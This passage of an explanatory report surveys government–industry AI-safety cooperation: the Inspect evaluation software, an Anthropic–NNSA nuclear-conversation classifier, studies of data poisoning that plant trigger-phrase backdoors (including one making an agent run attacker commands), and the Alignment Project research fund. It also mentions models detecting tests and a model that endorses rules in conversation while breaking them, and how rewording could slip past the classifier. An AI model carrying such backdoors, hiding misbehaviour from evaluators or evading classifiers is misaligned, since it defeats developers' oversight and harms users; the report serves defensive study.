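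Outsiders can build on Inspect without the UK AI Security Institute's approval. The institute's *Inspect AI* explains that separate packages can add new ways of scoring answers or drawing out a model's abilities. If the British government stopped supporting Inspect, other programmers could continue developing it from a copy, though they would need funding.

The tests come from more varied sources than the software. The dozens of evaluations that the institute released in November 2024 were the first in Inspect Evals, a shared collection it created with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute. Outside researchers contribute to the collection, which includes tests of dangerous abilities designed at Google DeepMind and 40 hacking challenges from Stanford University. None of these organisations had to show the others an unreleased model.

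METR and Apollo Research have both adopted Inspect for their own evaluations, and VIPS calls it a standard in AI safety and research circles. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* recorded 1,281 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 286 forks (copies people make to work on). These counts are a poor guide to how many others use Inspect, because a company could run it every day without adding to either number.

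### What common software makes comparable

Inspect was meant to make safety evaluations more consistent, as Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. It does make them easier to repeat, because two teams can run the same questions with the same instructions and scoring rule, then compare logs if their results differ.

But each team still chooses the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the grader. For instance, a team that left out the adjustments the British and American institutes made for o1 would have made the model look weaker.

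The choice of grader alone can change a score considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly. One team's grader rejects 10% of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones, so the team reports

80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.05 = 73

Another team's grader accepts every correct answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones:

80 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.25 = 85

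Both teams ran the same questions on the same model in the same software, but their scores differed by 12 points. They could find the cause by exchanging logs, but a company may refuse to share logs of an unreleased model. Countries that run joint tests face the same choices.

Updates can also affect results, so evaluators need to report which version they used. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, was still marked as beta. Judging by its version number, there have been about two releases a week since the launch.

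Shared software also cannot make different tests measure the same thing. The American and British cyber tests ranked o1 differently partly because they used different tasks, and running both in Inspect would not have changed that. Common public tasks would make scores easier to compare, but models could learn the answers, so evaluators may prefer to use open software but keep the questions secret.

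### Why neither partner could build the classifier alone

Evaluating AI models for nuclear risk depends unusually heavily on classified information. A company can hire specialists, but they cannot give it information that is still classified. According to the US Department of Energy's *AI*, the department, through NNSA, leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

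OpenAI tested o1 for nuclear and radiological risks without classified information, which limited the conclusions it could draw. It recruited nine experts in these topics, with experience in industry and government, to question a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI acknowledged that a full assessment would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

NNSA knew which questions were worrying, but it had neither Claude nor Anthropic's experience of monitoring users. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, limited computing facilities also prevented the agency from evaluating models quickly for nuclear threats. The fund, which pays for better technology in US agencies, began a $28.4 million investment in December 2025 that also covers wildfire monitoring and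 radiation emergencies.

The partners started with red teaming, in which experts test a system by trying to make it misbehave. From April 2024, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. The partners did not publish their findings.

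### Sharing expertise without sharing secrets

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish questions about nuclear weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a security classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.

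NNSA could not reveal all it knew, and Anthropic did not want to give the agency its users' conversations, so the partners then tested the classifier on synthetic (invented) prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them from NNSA's examples, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. The agency checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

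This solved the secrecy problem but may have made the classifier look better than it was. A system that developers repeatedly adjust after seeing its mistakes can become good at one kind of test prompt without improving as much on new ones. Anthropic's account does not mention setting aside new prompts for the final test. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because they have neither the prompts nor the indicators.

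### The reported accuracy

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and raised no false alarms. In *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Axios first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged, but later corrected the story.

Overall, 96.2% of the labels were right. Because the only errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures reveal the mix of prompts. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

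1 − 0.052h = 0.962

so h is about 0.73. Only about 27% of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in all.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80. The true rate could be far lower, but this test cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.01%, and the difference matters a great deal when the classifier monitors real users.

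### When harmful conversations are rare

The share of flagged conversations that are really harmful depends on how common harmful conversations are to begin with. If d is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, f is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, and h is the share of all conversations that are harmful, then

P(harmful if flagged) = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

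Suppose the classifier checks a million conversations and only ten are harmful. This number is invented, since Anthropic has not published the real one. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier would catch 9.5 of the ten on average. The number of false alarms depends on f:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
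| 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 3.7% | 9.5 | 37,000 | 0.03% |

All four false-alarm rates are compatible with Anthropic's test. At a rate of 1%, more than 99% of flags would be correct in a test where 73% of the prompts were harmful, but more than 99.9% of flags would be wrong among the million conversations. If Anthropic automatically banned every flagged user, it would ban about a thousand innocent users for every harmful one.

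A second check makes the classifier much more useful. Anthropic passes flagged conversations to a system that summarises and reviews several of them together. If this system cleared 99% of false alarms and kept 95% of the harmful conversations, a first-stage false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms and nine harmful conversations, few enough for people to read easily.

The classifier raised some false alarms once it was monitoring real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some harmless discussions of them, which the second check cleared. Anthropic concluded that the classifier still worked well, but published no error rates for real conversations.

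Missed cases are harder to count because nobody reviews a conversation that the classifier labels harmless. In one informal check, the classifier flagged worrying prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who didn't know it was running, but a real offender might disguise the question more carefully. If someone tried 20 different wordings, and each had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping detection, at least one would get through about 66% of the time. The classifier would probably flag the other attempts, though, which could still alert Anthropic to the person.

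### Whether Claude needs it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects anyone. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that Claude cannot reveal nuclear secrets if it never saw any in training.

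Khlaaf's argument is weaker if a model can do harm by piecing together public information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which followed workshops with nuclear security experts, identified this as a possible danger. But it found that an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not knowledge, which supports her suspicion that a filter on conversations adds little. The classifier might still help identify people with bad intentions, even if Claude could tell them nothing useful. Without the red-team findings, outsiders cannot judge how much Claude could have told such people.

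### Whether other companies have adopted it

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. It said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it hoped the partnership would be a blueprint for any developer wanting to build something similar with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

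There is no clear public sign that another company has done so. Five months after Anthropic's offer, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers only as one safeguard that developers could use, and did not report that any other member had one. Companies may have adopted the approach privately. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because the information could be dangerous.

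OpenAI has the closest comparable ties to the nuclear laboratories. According to its page about working with the Department of Energy, it put reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers across the NNSA laboratories. That project supports scientific research and does not monitor ChatGPT users. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it expected to cooperate more widely on safety, including nuclear risks, but did not announce a classifier.

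The original partnership has run into political trouble. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

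The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled that summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Neither ruling settled what would happen to the work with NNSA. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the agency, but would struggle to update the indicators or check new versions against secret knowledge.

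### From a small group to general use

Both tools began with very few people. UK AISI developed Inspect for its own tests and then published it, so outsiders can improve it for everyone by adding tests or reporting faults. New users add little work for the institute because they can download the software and read the documentation without asking for help.

Publishing the whole classifier would make it less effective. Someone with a copy could try different wordings until one escaped detection, and the indicators would show them what to avoid. Anthropic can safely publish the general method, which is to turn expert knowledge into indicators, generate invented conversations and have the experts check the labels. Developers could use this method for other dangers, but they would need experts in each one.

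For nuclear risks, those experts are mostly in government. If NNSA had to spend a year red-teaming each company's models, its limited staff and computers would delay every company. NNSA could save time by giving the existing indicators to other developers that meet its security requirements, or Anthropic could share the finished classifier with them in confidence. Sharing with a small group would be safer than general release because of the risk of leaks.

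Part of the work could still be shared more widely. NNSA could keep a secret set of test conversations on its own computers, run each company's classifier on them with open software such as Inspect, and report only the error rates. Developers could then compare their classifiers without seeing the conversations. To measure false-alarm rates accurately, the agency would need many more harmless conversations than the 80 or so in Anthropic's test. If a classifier raised no false alarms in 30,000 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.01%.

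## A data-poisoning study by a company, a government institute and universities

In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of how much bad data an attacker would have to slip into a language model's training set to change the model's behavior. The study involved far fewer secrets than the nuclear classifier, which depended on knowledge that neither partner in that project could fully share. The researchers trained their own models or used ones already available to outsiders, so Anthropic did not have to open Claude to its partners.

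### Poisoned data and trigger phrases

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, which almost anyone can add to. Data poisoning means putting material online to corrupt a model's training. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, attackers can use it to insert backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. For example, a model might normally protect private data but reveal it to anyone who types the phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

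Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. A 2024 study set this share at 0.1% for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need many more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic worked on both studies.

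### The main experiment

The researchers trained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the smallest model learned from 12 billion tokens and the largest from 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

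The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. By contrast, a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests becomes visible only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. If the tokens in a text have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the tokens before it, then

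perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If every token had a one in 20 chance of coming next, the perplexity would be 20. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

At every model size, perplexity rose by more than 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least, even though poisoned text made up a much bigger share of that model's training data. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across all four sizes by the end of training.

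### Why a fixed number matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number of the same length that an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
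| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Imagined larger model | 10 trillion | 6 million | 0.000004% |

Poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 22 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest if attackers needed a fixed share of the training data. If they need a fixed number, the model's size does not protect it. Larger training sets may even make an attack easier, because they draw on more websites where someone could plant text. The last row goes far beyond anything the researchers tested.

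An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Turing Institute wrote that it would be "relatively easy" to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles, according to The Independent. Anthropic, by contrast, thought that attackers' main problem was already getting text into a training set, and that knowing the exact number of documents would not help them much.

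Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted web comments would survive the collection and filtering of training data. Starting from a random web page, the chance was about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues considered this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them might have less effect than 250 much longer documents.

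### Other behaviours and later training

The researchers also taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data.

They found much the same in fine-tuning, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This time the backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests. For Llama, the researchers fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the total number of training examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

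success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

To keep the success rate the same while n grows, an attacker has to increase b, but only very slowly. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds

log(log 100,000 / log 1,000) / log(1 / 0.86) ≈ 3.4

poisoned examples, whatever the success rate. This is why the title calls the number "near-constant". The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

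A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not put the 72 models through the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. They tried a simple imitation of this training on other models. It almost eliminated Pythia's German backdoor, and 100 corrective examples reduced the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But these examples showed the model answering German questions in English, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who did not know what a backdoor did could not target it so precisely.

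The main result also concerns only gibberish output, and the largest of the 72 models was much smaller than a frontier model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

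### What researchers found in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both complex behaviour and later training in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, planting a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. The backdoor survived and worked better in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters they tested.

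The command backdoor needed more poisoned data than the gibberish backdoor, however. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned data to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This result is not directly comparable with the 2025 one, because it came from a single run and the model had gone through all the later training. It still suggests that some kinds of backdoor need more than 250 documents.

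Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival, then trained the models to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies' results may differ because of the behaviours, the models or the later training, so it is still unclear whether frontier models would be more vulnerable.

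Other researchers found that the share of poisoned data can matter. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), harmless-looking examples gave models a hidden liking for a target such as the United Kingdom. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so doubling the number made no difference when the share stayed the same. This may be because the liking had no trigger. Clean text rarely contains a trigger phrase, so it does little to weaken a backdoor that depends on one, but any clean example might weaken a general preference.

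Clean data can dilute a small number of poisoned examples, even when they contain a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 500 poisoned examples had less effect as the researchers added clean data, but 1,500 still had a strong effect even among 400,000 clean examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model predicted clean text less accurately as the poisoned share of its training data increased.

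### Whether publication helped defenders

Anthropic acknowledged that the 2025 findings might encourage attackers but argued that they would help defenders more. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

The 2026 results suggest that this inspection is difficult. The poison in *Phantom Transfer* survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including some designed by people who knew exactly how the attack worked. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected it. Graf and colleagues had an AI system rewrite the training text, which removed gibberish poison but left about two thirds of planted false claims in place.

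In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, with sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tested ways of finding the triggers. No method reliably found them all. The most successful one tried about 24,000 candidate phrases and ranked them by their effect, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender without that advantage would probably do worse.

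Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring human approval for risky commands. This could stop a harmful command even if nobody had found the backdoor, but it would not help much against a model that subtly favours one company.

### Who did what

The 2025 paper has 13 authors, and its statement of contributions makes it possible to trace most of the work.

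| Part of the work | Main contributors |
|---|---|
| Experiments that led to the central idea | Ed Chapman (Turing Institute) and Xander Davies (UK AISI and Oxford) |
| Main pretraining experiments | Javier Rando (Anthropic and ETH Zurich), advised by Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones (Anthropic) |
| Most of the Pythia and fine-tuning experiments | Alexandra Souly (UK AISI) |
| Help with design and analysis, and extra experiments | Four other Turing Institute researchers |
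| Leading the writing | Robert Kirk (UK AISI), with contributions from everyone, especially Rando |

Davies and Kirk led the project. The researchers used Baskerville, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, for the Pythia models. They also thank the team behind Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine at the University of Bristol. They do not say whose computers trained the 72 models, but Anthropic probably supplied the computers, since its staff ran that experiment.

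Universities played a less independent role than the list of partners suggests. In a post about the paper, Davies and Gal (2025) present it as joint work with OATML, their research group at Oxford. But no author came only from a university. Davies and Gal also worked at UK AISI, and Rando, the only author from ETH Zurich, also worked at Anthropic. Such double appointments make cooperation easier, but they bring in fewer outside views than a separate university team would.

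### Whether Anthropic could have done it alone

Anthropic could almost certainly have run the experiments by itself. At a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, somewhat less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A frontier company can afford this, but not most university groups. Carlini and Rando had the necessary expertise, and they worked on the 2026 agent study, which Anthropic carried out with members of its fellowship programme and no government partner.

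It is less clear whether Anthropic would have asked the question. Researchers at the Turing Institute and UK AISI ran the experiments behind the central idea, while Rando and Carlini's previous study had used a fixed percentage of poisoned data. The British partners could have tested the idea on Pythia without Anthropic. They might even have trained the 72 models on a public supercomputer, if they could get enough time on it. Working with Anthropic probably let them run a much larger experiment sooner.

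The partners also tested the idea on different behaviours and models, which makes the result more convincing than the gibberish experiment alone. But joint authorship mostly hides any disagreement about the evidence, because the partners agreed on one text before publication. When UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the Mythos 5 attack, readers could see where they disagreed.

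The joint study had more partners than the company-led one but was less open. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data from the joint study, because these might help attackers. Hu and colleagues published the code for the company-led study, although their backdoor was more dangerous, so outsiders can repeat that study more easily.

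## The Alignment Project, a pooled research fund

UK AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to pursue ideas they propose themselves, whereas the data-poisoning study was written entirely by people who worked for its three partners. The project's money and computing power come from governments, philanthropies and rival AI companies. It made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects.

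### How the fund grew

The UK government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offered researchers up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 six more backers had joined and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft's contribution.

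| Type of backer | Joined at the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the research funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies, investors and other organisations | The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

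The backers mainly share a way of finding and checking proposals. They do not put all their money into one account, and each may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. CIFAR, for example, committed $1 million and used it for four Canadian projects, as Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

Pooling the money lets researchers reach several funders with one application, and a new donor does not need to set up its own competition. When OpenAI joined, reviewers had already vetted more good proposals than the fund could afford, so OpenAI's money could go straight to the unfunded ones.

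### From application to award

UK AISI published a research agenda on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these two questions into problems for particular disciplines, running from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or an economist can find a suitable one. Researchers could also propose topics that were not on the list.

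UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Institute staff called research sponsors judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. The timetable left a week between the deadline and the first decisions, so with more than 800 applications, the sponsors cannot have spent long on each one unless they started before the deadline.

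Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. The sponsor took no part in the final decision, because someone who had helped write a proposal might favour it. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board chose the winners.

| Stage | Number | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | Over 800 | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | About 12.6% |
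| Funded | 60 | About 7.5% |

These counts come from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The true percentages are slightly lower, since the institute gives the number of applications only as "800+". About 59% of shortlisted applicants won funding. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the winners were in only eight countries.

The average award was about

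£27 million / 60 = £450,000

At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the later backers funded about 27 more. If the £27 million includes £5 million of AWS credits, the average in cash was closer to £367,000. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The four Canadian projects were among the smaller ones, each receiving 165,000 Canadian dollars (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year.

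Winners could also receive computing credits and regular advice from an alignment researcher at the institute. UK AISI's *How to apply* says most projects would last between six months and two years. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. A large university can easily wait for the money, but a small non-profit may find it harder to pay salaries in the meantime. Companies could apply too, but private investors might ask them for a share of the business in return for funding.

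### What the grants pay for

Much of the money pays for researchers' time. At the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, a grant supports five people working full time for two years on "test awareness", a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. This ability made UK AISI's comparison of Mythos 5 with newer models hard to interpret. The ELLIS Institute (2026) plans to open-source its benchmarks and its methods for identifying test awareness inside a model and reducing it.

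LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, to help the model separate fact from opinion. Another part proposes hypotheses and a verifier checks them, and these two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone.

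The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect behaviour. They and their colleagues are applying this work to AI systems, which, unlike people, can be made to forget by their developers. For example, an AI agent could read a confidential document, answer one question about it and then forget everything else in it. The project examines how choices about memory might make AI systems easier to control.

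Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Developers usually cannot predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped to design one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The researchers will test it on larger models and see whether they can use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

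Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, who holds one of the Canadian grants, is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model fails once in a million prompts, the chance that 100,000 random prompts will reveal no failure at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

Jiang plans to estimate such small probabilities with statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events.

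### Company money and independence

OpenAI said that its gift would not influence how the fund selects projects. The timetable supports this for the first round, because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced the gift the following February. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the money as a way to fund more proposals that had already passed review. In a later round, however, researchers would know that OpenAI was a backer, and some might avoid proposing work that could embarrass it.

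Some of the fund's expert advisers also have ties to companies. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The advisers guide the direction of the research, while the panel and the selection board assess the proposals.

Bengio's position raises a more direct question about conflicts of interest, since he advises the fund and founded LawZero, which won a grant. UK AISI promised in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications. Its announcement of the awards named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he was an adviser or explain how reviewers had handled the conflict. LawZero may well have deserved the money, but outsiders cannot check that the process was fair.

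Grantees own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can extend that licence to others, possibly including the companies that back the fund. This arrangement suits people who want developers to adopt the research quickly.

UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the project and who paid for it. It also advised them to check their funder's requirements before releasing results. A start-up with private investors may have to keep commercial secrets, whereas the ELLIS Institute can promise open-source results.

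UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grantees cloud-computing credits and API credits, which pay for using models through public developer interfaces. The fund does not promise any special access to frontier models. Researchers can run open models on rented computers and study their internals, but they cannot do this with Claude or ChatGPT.

OpenAI argued that frontier companies are best placed to do research that needs their models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can explore theory and less fashionable ideas. This division of work makes sense for a project on economics or statistics. But if outsiders do only that kind of work, nobody outside the companies will check how well the companies' alignment methods work.

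City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* made a related criticism when the fund launched. It warned that the government might be overstating its access to AI models, because companies provide access voluntarily and UK AISI's tests had not included direct access to weights or training data. It also argued that relying heavily on corporate partners raised questions about independence.

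The first point applies more to the institute's testing than to the fund, since a research grant gives nobody the right to inspect a model, but it is a fair warning against presenting the fund as a form of oversight. On the second point, company support is substantial. OpenAI's gift and the full AWS offer would together make up about 39% of the £27 million, if that total includes the AWS credits, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute. But no company pays for most of the fund, and sharing the cost makes it easier for the fund to manage without one of its backers.

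### A result that questions a popular method

By September 2026 the fund had helped pay for at least one published study that criticised a prominent alignment method. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when developers train a model on documents about how it should behave before training it on examples of good behaviour. Developers cannot show a model an example for every situation, so they hope the documents will teach it principles it can apply to new ones. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, also supported the study.

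The researchers invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. They trained one version of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the first model did, so an evaluator who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

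Another experiment tested whether the model would apply rules it had read about but never practised. The later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the model made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had not read about the charter. The documents therefore helped, but not enough to rely on. Much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed demonstrations of these two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

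Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may not match what frontier companies do, and call for more openness about research. Their largest model had 110 billion parameters, and the charter was much simpler than the values a company might want to teach. The study is good evidence that the method can be fragile, but only the companies can easily check whether their own versions share this weakness. The study also suggests that a fund backed by companies can support research they may find unwelcome.

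### The missing second round

In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI later changed its website, without giving a reason, to say that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

By then the fund had lost some of the people behind it. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of the institute's alignment team, which had run the fund, were joining researchers from Timaeus, an alignment research group, to found a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as a founder, along with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the alignment team. With 16 backers, the fund can survive losing a donor more easily than losing members of the small team that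 runs it. The departures probably made another round harder to organise, because the process relied on alignment researchers to screen proposals and advise applicants.

### Comparison with single funders

The Alignment Project's first round was £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift to the fund. That is more than three times the $10 million OpenAI offered through its Superalignment Fast Grants, which it launched in December 2023 with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the fund was three quarters of the size of that earlier programme.

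A company that runs its own programme can choose the questions and work more closely with the researchers. Anthropic's staff worked this way with the company's fellows on the 2026 study of agent backdoors. UK AISI's grantees get advice from a government researcher and are more independent of any one company, but they may know less about how frontier developers train their models.

Some individual funders are much larger than the companies' programmes. Transformer compared the fund's original £15 million with the £59 million that ARIA, one of its backers, had committed to a separate AI safety project. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million on one call for safety research in 2025, slightly more than the Alignment Project's first round.

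Coefficient Giving has since promised Resolution up to $160 million. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part is about three times what the Alignment Project awarded to all 60 projects. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the money on to other researchers, so some of the people who ran the government's fund will again choose whom to support, this time with a single donor's money.

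## Joint model testing by the international network of institutes

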